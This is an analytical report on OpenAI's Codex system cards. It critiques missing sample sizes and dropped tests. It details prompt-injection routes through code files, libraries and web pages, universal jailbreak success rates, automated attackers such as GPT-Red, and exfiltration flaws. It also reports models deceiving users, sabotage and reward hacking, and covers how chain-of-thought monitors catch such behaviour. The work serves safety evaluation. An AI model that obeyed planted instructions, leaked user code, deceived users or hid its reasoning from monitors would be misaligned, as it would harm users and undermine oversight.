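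The exception is mental health, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.519, compared with 0.684 for gpt-5.1-thinking. The test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In almost half of them, the Codex model produced something that OpenAI's policy forbids. The gap would be statistically significant with as few as 70 cases per model. OpenAI does not mention the drop, and summarises the table by writing that the Codex model "generally performs on par with or higher than" gpt-5.1-thinking.

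The model still scored above gpt-5-thinking's 0.466, so it may have missed only part of an improvement that OpenAI made in GPT-5.1. That would fit with its being built on an unnamed update to OpenAI's reasoning model, though nothing in the card confirms this explanation.

The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, published a month later, makes the size of the drop less certain. It gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a revised mental health score of 0.597, which is 8.7 points below gpt-5.1-thinking instead of 16.5, if the test itself stayed the same. The model's score on emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, falls from 0.917 to 0.826. The other ten scores in the table match the November figures to three decimal places, so OpenAI probably reran or regraded only these two tests, which it had described as new and liable to change when it introduced them.

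GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.896 on mental health, but scores fell in eight of the twelve categories, including from 0.972 to 0.908 on erotic content.

### Whether small drops are noise

OpenAI attributed GPT-5-Codex's four lower scores to noise, which can be large in a small category. For example, o4-mini gave 28 correct answers out of 30 on extremist propaganda, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 79% to 98%. A single failure in 30 gives a score of 0.97, the same as codex-1's score on hate.

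The Production Benchmarks seem to include categories that are just as small. Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Codex documents of November and December 2025, every score on personal data is 1.000, 0.966 or 0.931, which match 29, 28 and 27 correct answers out of 29. On extremism, the scores 0.989, 0.978 and 0.922 match one, two and seven failures in 90 cases. Set sizes of 29 and 90 are the simplest explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed them, and larger sets could produce the same scores.

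Scores for the same model also vary between tests. OpenAI gave gpt-5.1-thinking 1.000 on personal data in November and 0.931 in December, a difference of two answers if the category has 29 cases. Over the same period, its score on sexual content involving minors rose from 0.901 to 0.935. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026 lists the same model at 0.913 in that category and at 0.855 on violence, where it had scored 0.930 in both earlier cards. OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat and that it tests the latest version of each model, so some of these differences may reflect real changes in the model.

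Mistakes by the automated grader add further uncertainty. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.2's failures on images related to self-harm, it found that the grader had marked some acceptable answers as unsafe.

OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5-Codex's drops are noise is plausible, since the largest was 3.6 points. A drop of that size would need about 350 cases per model to be statistically significant for self-harm instructions, and more than 1,100 for harassment. GPT-5-Codex's 3.7-point gain on threatening hate could just as well be noise, but OpenAI applied the explanation only to the losses.

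OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the number of cases or a margin of error. By March 2026 it was at least testing for significance, since it describes GPT-5.4 Thinking's gains on non-violent illicit activity and self-harm as "statistically significant".

### Jailbreaks

OpenAI used StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, to test whether a model still refuses when a user tries to jailbreak it. In the version it describes, OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content and checks the answer with its usual graders.

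codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 scored 0.97. GPT-5-Codex was slightly below gpt-5-thinking on three of four types of request and equal on the fourth, with no gap larger than 0.006. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and gpt-5.1-thinking both scored 0.967. None of these results suggests that coding training made the 2025 models noticeably easier to jailbreak.

GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.933, failing twice as often as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI called this acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation. gpt-5.2-thinking scored 0.975, but OpenAI had removed the easiest cases from that test and did not say whether it did the same for the Codex model. If it did not, the Codex model took an easier test, and the real gap between the two is probably wider than the difference in scores.

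StrongReject contains only known jailbreaks, but attackers can keep inventing new ones. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex with its monitor switched on. According to OpenAI, the institute developed a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests.

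## Resisting instructions hidden in code and web pages

Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, a prompt injection usually comes from a third party. The user may never see the planted instruction and is often the person it harms. Language models are vulnerable because the user's request, the project's files and the output of every command all reach them as text, so an instruction planted in a file can look much like any other sentence.

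### How an injection reaches a coding agent

codex-1 worked with its network connection off, which left an attacker few routes. OpenAI lists the connected GitHub repository, its dependencies (the outside software libraries a project uses) and whatever the user had put into the environment. Those routes can still be wide. A large project may depend on hundreds of libraries that strangers maintain, and an agent may read their code while tracing an error.

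GPT-5-Codex could also search the web and make network calls from a user's own machine, so OpenAI added websites, documentation and search results to the list. An agent that looks up an error message might open a page that an attacker wrote for that search.

All three Codex documents say the agent could leak data such as the user's codebase, add a backdoor (a hidden way into a program), or delete files or database contents.

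The sandbox protects against only some of these harms. With the network off, the agent cannot send the codebase to a stranger or reach a remote database. It can still delete files in the project folder, and it can write a backdoor because it has to be able to write code. The main defences against a backdoor are the model's resistance to hidden instructions and the user's review of the diff. A reviewer can easily miss one bad line among several hundred, and the damage begins only when the user runs or publishes the code outside the sandbox.

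### Training the model to rank its instructions

OpenAI based its training on the Instruction Hierarchy, a 2024 framework that ranks the sources of a model's instructions. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. For o3, OpenAI ranked system messages first, then developer messages, which come from whoever builds a product on the model, then user messages. OpenAI generated examples in which these messages conflicted and trained the model to follow the higher-ranked one.

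A comment in a code file belongs to none of these ranks. The agent finds it while working, so it should treat the comment as information with no authority of its own. For codex-1, OpenAI therefore created new training data and taught the model to ignore injections in the coding environment. It also reused hierarchy and injection data from some of its earlier models. The two later Codex documents repeat the point about new training data but don't mention the older data, though OpenAI may well have kept using it.

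Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug in how a program handles dates, and a file in the project contains a note telling AI agents to stop work. The agent should fix the bug and ideally mention the note. But it cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file, so it has to judge whether each one serves the user's request. For example, the same project may have a page with the command developers must use to run the tests, and the user would want the agent to use it.

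OpenAI published no examples from this training and did not explain how it rewarded the model. It also did not report whether the trained models still followed legitimate instructions in project files. A model that ignored every instruction in those files would resist injections very well but would be frustrating to use.

Later work suggests that hierarchy training can help a model resist attacks it has not seen in training. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions and tested it on outside benchmarks. On TensorTrust, its score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 for conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.86 to 0.94 for conflicts between system and user. Scores on the other benchmarks improved by 0.07 or less, partly because the model already did well on some of them. These results are encouraging for the method, but OpenAI has not published a comparable before-and-after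 result for any 2025 Codex model.

### The Codex test and its scores

OpenAI built a test suite for injections in the Codex environment. The suite contains several types of attack, and OpenAI describes two of them. One tries to make the model abandon its current coding task. The other tells the model to do something specific in a later step, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. OpenAI reports these scores:

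| Measure | codex-1 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections ignored during coding tasks | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |

OpenAI does not give the size of the suite, so the rise from 0.98 to 1 could come from a single case, as with the malware scores.

OpenAI described the test suite in the same words in May, September and November, although Codex gained web access during that time. OpenAI does not say whether it added tests with attacks hidden in web pages or search results. If it did not, the two later models' scores cover only some of the ways OpenAI says hidden instructions can reach them.

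### What repeated attempts do to a 2% failure rate

An attacker can try more than once, so even a 2% failure rate can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 51% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100.

An attacker can target many people at once by planting an instruction in a popular library. If 10,000 Codex sessions read it, a 2% success rate would mean about 200 successful attacks.

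The assumption that attempts are independent is probably false. The 2% might come from a few attacks that nearly always work, while the rest never do. In that case, repeating a failed attack would rarely help, but an attacker who found a working one could keep using it. Attackers can also learn from failures and reword their attacks, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

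Tests by Anthropic, a rival developer, show that real attacks can depart far from the formula. VentureBeat reports that in the tests, published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate by the eighth, so some of the model's defences evidently held up much better than the 17.8% average suggests. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

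OpenAI published only one number per model for the Codex suite, so readers cannot tell how likely an attack is to succeed if it is repeated. A company deciding whether to let Codex read untrusted web pages would have found it more useful to know the share of attacks that succeed at least once in ten or a hundred tries.

### What a score of 1 can show

The two attacks OpenAI describes are much milder than the harms it warns about. Printing a silly word does no damage, and abandoning a task wastes some of the user's time. OpenAI may have included attempts to leak code or add backdoors among the other types of attack, but it doesn't say so.

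Mild attacks may be harder to resist than serious ones. A model asked to send a password to a stranger may refuse because the request is obviously harmful, but a request to print a word would not trigger its other safety training. On the other hand, the word "HACKED!" is a strong sign of an attack, while a competent attacker would make the instruction look like an ordinary part of the job. So the test could either understate or overstate how well the models resist serious attacks.

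The second example's one realistic feature is that the instruction takes effect later. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compacted its history before then, it might keep the injected sentence but lose the context showing that the sentence came from a web page. This is speculation, and OpenAI has published no test of it.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the attacks were new to the models. OpenAI created the training data and the test suite for the same purpose, and none of the Codex documents explains how it kept them apart. The documents also don't state whether the attacks were fixed in advance or adapted to the model's responses. A fixed set mainly tests whether a model resists attacks OpenAI already knows about.

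OpenAI was more open in December 2025 about the injection tests for its general models. One test, Agent JSK, hides instructions in simulated email, and the other, PlugInject, hides them in function calls, which are a model's requests to other software. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI acknowledges that both tests are "splits of the data we used for training" and so don't show how well a model handles new attacks.

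| Model | Email attacks resisted (Agent JSK) | Function-call attacks resisted (PlugInject) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1-instant | 0.575 | 0.902 |
| gpt-5.2-instant | 0.997 | 0.929 |
| gpt-5.1-thinking | 0.811 | 0.996 |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | 0.978 | 0.996 |

The faster, non-reasoning model failed 0.3% of the email attacks, down from 42.5% one generation earlier. OpenAI calls both models "strongly robust to known attacks", which is fair, and warns that such tests overstate models' robustness. The same warning would apply to the Codex score of 1 if that suite had the same overlap with training data.

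gpt-5.1-thinking is the model OpenAI compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it failed almost a fifth of the email attacks. The two scores can't be set side by side because the tests are different, but the gap is a reason not to assume that resistance in one setting carries over to another.

OpenAI then published no prompt-injection score for GPT-5.2-Codex. The introduction to the model's addendum mentions special training against prompt injections, but the document has no section on them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already scored 1 on the old suite, so the suite could no longer show an improvement. That may be why OpenAI dropped it, though a harder test would also have solved the problem.

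### The parent models

OpenAI tested whether o3 followed the ranking of its instructions. It reported the same results for o4-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI gives the share of cases in which each model followed the right instruction:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message conflicts with user message | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| System message conflicts with developer message | 0.86 | 0.68 |
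| System message conflicts with user message | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Tutor must withhold an answer (system message) | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Tutor must withhold an answer (developer message) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Protecting a phrase from user messages | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Protecting a phrase from developer messages | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Protecting a password from user messages | 0.99 | 1 |
| Protecting a password from developer messages | 0.99 | 0.98 |

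In the tutor tests, the model has to help with a maths problem without giving away the answer, while the user tries to trick it into revealing it. In the phrase and password tests, the system message forbids the model to output certain words, and a lower-ranked message is designed to elicit them.

o3 guarded secrets well but got 14% to 21% of the plain conflicts wrong. This doesn't mean that codex-1, at 0.98, had become far more obedient to the hierarchy. The plain conflicts are between people who are all entitled to give the model some instructions, while the author of an injection has no such right. It may be easier to ignore someone with no authority than to work out which of two legitimate instructions should win.

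The o4-mini scores are more worrying for Codex users. That model followed the wrong instruction in a quarter to a third of the plain conflicts. In May 2025, OpenAI released a version of it for use on developers' own computers without publishing an injection score for that version. The extra training for Codex may have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for prompt injection in three ways. The first test checks whether the model resists instructions planted in web pages it reads while researching a question. The second plants instructions in the output of tools such as connectors, which link ChatGPT to services like email. OpenAI describes the third only as a coding-related evaluation. It doesn't say whether this is the same as the Codex suite, so readers can't tell whether the results for GPT-5-Codex are directly comparable with those for GPT-5, its parent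 model.

OpenAI also added a safeguard that does not depend on the model's judgement. Once ChatGPT has called a connector, it can open only cached copies of web pages, so even if the model follows an injected instruction, it cannot send the user's private data out through a live web request.

Outside testers also examined GPT-5. Two groups spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT's connectors and safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran an injection benchmark on 20 models. Willison (2025) reproduced OpenAI's chart of the results, with commentary, in *GPT-5*. Within ten tries, attacks succeeded against gpt-5-thinking in 56.8% of cases and against o3 in 62.7%. On a single try, the rates were about 6% and 13%, judging by the height of the bars.

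gpt-5-thinking had the lowest rate of all the models on the chart. Willison called that a big improvement but also a strong sign that prompt injection remained unsolved. Both judgements seem right. The ten-try figure is especially sobering beside the 0.98 that GPT-5-Codex scored a month later, although the coding training and the different attacks prevent any direct comparison.

The chart provides another check on whether the tries were independent. A 6% single-try rate implies 46% after ten independent tries, about eleven points below the reported figure. The attacker may have improved with each try, but a single-try rate of 8% would also explain the gap, and the bar is hard to read that precisely. For o3, the same calculation gives 75%, well above the actual 62.7%. Most of the other models show the same pattern as o3, probably because some attack goals were much harder than others.

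### Tests with an attacker that adapts

Gray Swan has since used a more demanding method to test coding agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker called Shade, which learned from a range of strategies, including real attack techniques from Gray Swan's public competitions. Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding agents and personal assistants at work. In each, it chose a place where an outsider could reasonably have planted text of any length. It then replayed the session from that point on the model under test, with an injection written by Shade. The attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the assigned objective.

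This method addresses several doubts about the Codex suite. The injection sits where a real attacker could put it, and an attack succeeds only if it achieves a definite objective. However, a model may behave oddly when it takes over a session that another model began. Gray Swan also trained Shade against Anthropic's Claude models, so the attacker may be better at fooling Claude than other models. For both reasons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models.

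OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find successful prompt injections. It then tested GPT-Red on scenarios kept out of that training and found that the model could produce a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers.

This result is more informative about the November scores than anything in the Codex documents. GPT-5.1 belongs to the same generation as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had ignored every injection in OpenAI's coding suite. The two are different models, and 84% is the share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of attacks that worked. But a model family that had looked fairly safe against human attackers turned out to be weak against a persistent automated one. There is little reason to think the Codex version would have resisted every such attack.

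OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a terminal version of Codex powered by the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red had to make the agent leak sensitive data in ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to act as the attacker. Ten tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that Codex could be made to leak data and that the attacker's strength affects the result.

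GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions directly. According to The Hacker News, it worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6 and published results against it in an update on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the average success rates. Direct attacks, which come from the user, worked on Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as emails, web pages and code repositories, worked far more often:

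| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |

An indirect attack on Sol was therefore about 75 times as likely to work as a direct one. This is especially concerning for coding agents, since nearly everything they read comes from files and tools. At Sol's 3.77% failure rate, an attacker would need about 18 independent attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 35 at codex-1's 2%. Sol is still very unlikely to be the weaker model, because it was tested against a trained attacker, while codex-1 was tested against a suite of attacks that may have been fixed and familiar.

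Luna, the smallest of the three, resisted hidden instructions best, although it did worst on the test of destructive actions. The differences between the models are small, and may arise because more capable models are better at carrying out whatever they have been tricked into doing.

TechRepublic stresses that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often agents encounter hostile text and what the surrounding software allows them to do. The rates may also make the models look more secure than they are, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red, the same attacker it used for testing. A different attacker could find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

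The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as reporting that its latest model scores above 97% on several older tests of prompt injection in developer tools and browsing. OpenAI describes those tests as saturated, meaning they can no longer measure much progress. Codex-1 scored 0.98 on the Codex suite in May 2025, so by that standard the suite was saturated from the start.

### Weaknesses in the software around the model

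Security researchers have also attacked Codex as a complete product. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how an injection gave a researcher remote control of a Codex machine. OpenAI received a report of the attack on 10 June 2025 and closed it as not applicable the same day. The machine needed internet access to contact the attacker, and OpenAI had begun letting users turn on that access a week earlier.

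A flaw from 2026 shows that turning off the agent's network access may not be enough to prevent data theft. According to the security company Rapid7, the Codex desktop app for macOS automatically loaded remote images that appeared in the model's replies. An attacker whose injection succeeded could use this to steal source code, passwords for other services, or data from connected tools, without the user clicking on anything. Because the app made the connection itself, a sandbox that restricted only the agent's commands would presumably not have blocked it. Rapid7 knows of no attacks that used the flaw.

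## Behaviours the Codex documents do not report

OpenAI's cards for o3 and GPT-5 cover several behaviours that its Codex documents mention only briefly or leave out. The table compares ten of them. "Measured" means the document OpenAI published with the model gives at least one number for the behaviour. "Described" means the document discusses the behaviour, or training aimed at it, without a number. "Later" means OpenAI left the behaviour out at release but reported on it in a later model's card.

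| Behaviour | o3 | codex-1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | later | measured | measured | absent | later | described |
| Deception in real conversations | later | absent | measured | absent | later | absent |
| Reward hacking | measured | absent | described | absent | absent | described |
| Sycophancy | absent | absent | measured | absent | absent | absent |
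| Factual hallucination | measured | absent | measured | absent | later | absent |
| Instruction hierarchy | measured | described | measured | described | absent | described |
| Over-refusal | measured | described | described | described | absent | described |
| Evaluation awareness | absent | absent | described | absent | absent | described |
| Insecure code | absent | described | absent | absent | absent | absent |
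| Outside testing | measured | absent | measured | absent | absent | measured |

OpenAI published numbers at release in 11 of 30 cells for the three parent models and in two for the three Codex models. The choice of rows favours the parent models because it leaves out malware refusal and destructive actions, which OpenAI measured in its coding models.

The GPT-5.1 column has no measurements from the time of release, because OpenAI included none of these behaviours in that model's short addendum.

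### Behaviours tested only in the parent

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o in spring 2025 because it was sycophantic. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, gpt-5-main, the faster model in the series, was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

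OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for a Codex model. Sycophancy could do real damage in code review, which GPT-5-Codex was trained to do. If a developer asks for a review of a change they are obviously proud of, a sycophantic agent might approve it instead of pointing out its flaws. GPT-5's low score is somewhat reassuring, but it was measured in chat conversations, before the model had the extra coding training.

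Factual hallucination, or inventing facts, is a similar case. In OpenAI's tests, o3 wrongly answered 51% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. On questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor o1 (33% against 16%). OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The GPT-5 card reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT, the share of claims containing an error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3.

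These tests would miss some of the ways a coding agent can hallucinate. It might call a function that a library does not have, which usually causes an error as soon as the code runs. It might also try to install a software package that does not exist, which is more dangerous because an attacker could publish malicious code under the invented name. Even a good score for the parent model is therefore weak evidence about how often Codex makes such mistakes.

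Even a reasonable assumption that an untested model behaves like its predecessor can be wrong, as GPT-5.1 shows. In November 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's and gave no deception rate. Figures it published in December suggest that GPT-5.1 had been much more deceptive in real traffic than the model before it.

The GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026 gives two examples of deceptive behaviours that OpenAI's researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

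### Insecure code

OpenAI has not published how often any of the six models writes insecure code. The codex-1 addendum lists "buggy or insecure code" among the mistakes Codex can make, but OpenAI's only countermeasures there are the sandbox and the user's review. The sandbox does not help much, because users export the finished code and run it elsewhere. The two later Codex documents have no section on coding mistakes, although the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card covers one kind, the loss of a user's data.

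Suppose a user asks for a search box for an online shop, and the agent writes code that inserts whatever a customer types directly into a database command. The search box passes its tests, but an attacker can type part of a database command into it and read other customers' records. A reward for passing tests would not discourage this unless a test checked for it.

The Codex documents do not report how often the models write web applications that others can break into. OpenAI could have measured this by asking the models for ordinary features without mentioning security and then attacking the results. It already had a related test, CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2-Codex later scored 87% on CVE-Bench, according to OpenAI.

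### Tests OpenAI dropped between releases

After May 2025, OpenAI published no further results from its impossible-task test or its larger malware benchmark. In December it also stopped reporting results from the malware golden set and the prompt-injection suite. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum has no results from Apollo Research.

OpenAI had less reason to drop the impossible-tasks test than the two tests on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already scored 1. In May, it wrote that it expected "continuous improvements in this area" as it invested further in the training, and a second score would have shown whether those improvements happened.

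If the rate of honest admissions had fallen from 85% to 60% in GPT-5-Codex, users could not have known, and might have kept trusting its reports as much as codex-1's. There is no evidence of a fall that large, but Apollo's findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max make some decline a realistic possibility.

Apollo tested GPT-5.2-Codex at some point, since OpenAI included the model's sabotage score in the system card for its successor. It is unclear whether Apollo had finished testing when OpenAI published the addendum in December.

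### Codex tests without a score for the parent

OpenAI did not publish o3's score on the test of impossible tasks, any parent model's score on the malware golden set, or o3's score on the Codex injection suite. Codex-1 ignored 98% of the attacks in that suite, but without o3's score, this doesn't show how much codex-1's special training helped. The training made no difference that the test could detect if o3 would also have ignored 98%, but it may have removed about 93% of the failures if o3 would have ignored 70%.

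OpenAI did publish a direct comparison on a coding-related safety test, in which GPT-5.2-Codex broke the policy on cybersecurity requests more often than gpt-5.2-thinking. One result cannot establish a general pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that a Codex model is as safe as the model it is based on.

### Missing sample sizes and margins of error

None of the Codex documents gives a confidence interval for OpenAI's own safety tests, although OpenAI reports uncertainty for other results. For capability tests, it calculates 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts, and warns that this can understate the uncertainty in very small datasets. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI separates statistically significant changes in gpt-5-main's safety scores from noise. It also gives an interval for a comparison on violent attack planning, in which outside experts judged gpt-5-thinking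 safer than o3 in 65.1% of cases (63.7% to 66.5%).

Knowing the sample size helps readers judge whether a difference between two results is due to chance. OpenAI reported o3's hallucination rate on SimpleQA as 0.51 in April 2025 and 0.46 in August. With 4,000 questions each time, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.02, so the model or OpenAI's testing method had probably changed.

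Readers can't do the same calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose score on emotional reliance fell by nine points between the November and December documents. A fall that large could easily be chance in a set of 50 conversations, but almost certainly not in a set of 500.

Short test descriptions cause a similar difficulty, as with the prompt-injection suite, where readers cannot tell how far the attacks resembled the training data.

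### Outside testing

OpenAI says more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. The two groups that looked for prompt injections in ChatGPT reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before release. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used more than 70 internal specialists and almost a million automated conversations. It found that gpt-5-thinking typically refused explicit requests for working attack code, although attacks tailored over several messages sometimes succeeded.

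OpenAI reports no outside testing of codex-1 or GPT-5-Codex. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used METR, Apollo and Irregular, a security company that measured how well the model could attack simulated systems. As OpenAI describes their work, none of them tried to get the model to write malware or to get past its defences against prompt injection. After Codex was released, independent researchers found ways to attack it through injected instructions.

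The results of an outside test also depend heavily on its conditions. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29, whereas OpenAI found the newer model clearly stronger at hacking. OpenAI notes that Irregular did not fully use compaction, which may explain much of the disagreement.

### Codex variants without their own document

At least four coding models from 2025 appear to have had no safety document of their own. One was the version of o4-mini that OpenAI made the default in Codex CLI in May. Another was GPT-5.1-Codex, which came out days before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other two were the small models GPT-5-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, both from November.

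The GPT-5.1 addendum covers only GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. The few safety results for GPT-5.1-Codex come from the cards of later models. None of the three Codex documents mentions the small models.

A larger model's results are a poor substitute for testing a smaller one. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 79% of the questions wrongly, compared with 51% for o3, and OpenAI explains that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. In the GPT-5 series, the smaller model gave fewer wrong answers, with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 40% for gpt-5-thinking, because the smaller one declined to answer about half of the questions. Only testing a small coding model could show whether it is more or less honest than the main one.

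### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI published conversational tests of its Codex models, including one on emotional reliance, but left out scores for over-refusal of security work and for insecure code, which matter more to programmers. It did so even though it says that it does not intend the models for general chat and that conversational tests do not reflect the real-world risk of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those are good reasons to leave out tests of general knowledge or emotional reliance.

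OpenAI also relies on the parent model's card. It again describes the extra training data for GPT-5-Codex as emphasising a human-like coding style, but the training seems to have changed more than style. In the November card, GPT-5-Codex passed two of four simulated attacks, while GPT-5 failed all four. Coding training that changes a model's hacking ability could also change its conduct.

OpenAI's other main argument is that the product has safeguards. These limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not make its reports more honest or its code more secure. Reviewing the diff can help with both problems, but only if the user has the time and skill to find them.

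Some commentary on the documents was favourable. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a LessWrong post about the launch of codex-1, notes that OpenAI could easily have said the model did not need a system card, and describes the precautions as reasonable. The credit is fair, since eight pages on a variant gave users information they would not otherwise have had.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, makes a broader complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It argues that the companies write the standards they assess themselves against, and that those standards are largely inadequate. The complaint applies to the Codex documents in at least one respect, since OpenAI chose which tests to repeat and so could drop the test of impossible tasks without giving a reason.

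### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or works against its developer's intentions.

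According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. Among other things, the law prohibits large AI developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reports that OpenAI considers the safeguards necessary only when high cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the company had said so in the model's card.

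The card makes this defence harder to assess. When discussing simulated attacks, OpenAI describes the model's successes as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The model could have improved without reaching the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, so the defence depends on what that level was.

In July 2026, some experts were still questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented safeguards against misalignment for models it uses on a large scale inside the company (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*).

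The dispute has only a limited bearing on the gaps in the 2025 documents. OpenAI published the documents before the law took effect, and the allegation concerns what the company said about its safeguards, not test results it left out. A ban on misleading statements is also easier to apply to a false claim than to missing results. The ban could even encourage developers to make fewer specific claims.

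### Results OpenAI published later

OpenAI has filled some of the gaps, usually in the card of a newer model:

| Date | Card | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | o3's deception rates |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5-Codex's results on destructive actions and simulated attacks |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | gpt-5.1-thinking's results on deception and prompt injection |
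| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Apollo's sabotage score for GPT-5.2-Codex |
| April 2026 | o3 and GPT-5, updated | tests of how well a monitor can use the models' reasoning |

These additions are useful for research, but most came too late for people deciding whether to use the model. OpenAI added the new section to the o3 card about a year after releasing o3. It still has not published sycophancy or insecure-code scores for any of the three Codex models, or false-completion scores for the two later ones.

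### Chain-of-thought monitorability

The sections that OpenAI added in April 2026 concern monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect safety-relevant behaviour from what a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI used a suite by Guan and colleagues with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Its main metric, called g-mean², combines the share of problem cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate). A squared geometric mean of two rates is simply their product:

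g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the problem cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the harmless cases.

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and varied the information it was given. A monitor given the model's reasoning did much better than one given only its actions and final answers, and it generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI found GPT-5 Thinking easier to monitor than o3 on average across the environments. The o3 section names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model under test, which is probably a copying error, since the results it discusses are o3's.

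OpenAI also tested controllability, which is how well a model can follow a user's instructions about its own reasoning. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't easily hide a plan from a monitor either. OpenAI reports that o3's controllability approached 1% for longer chains of thought and GPT-5 Thinking's was similarly low.

These results lend support to OpenAI's estimates of how often o3 and gpt-5-thinking deceived users. Those estimates came from a monitor of this kind and would mean little if the models' reasoning were uninformative.

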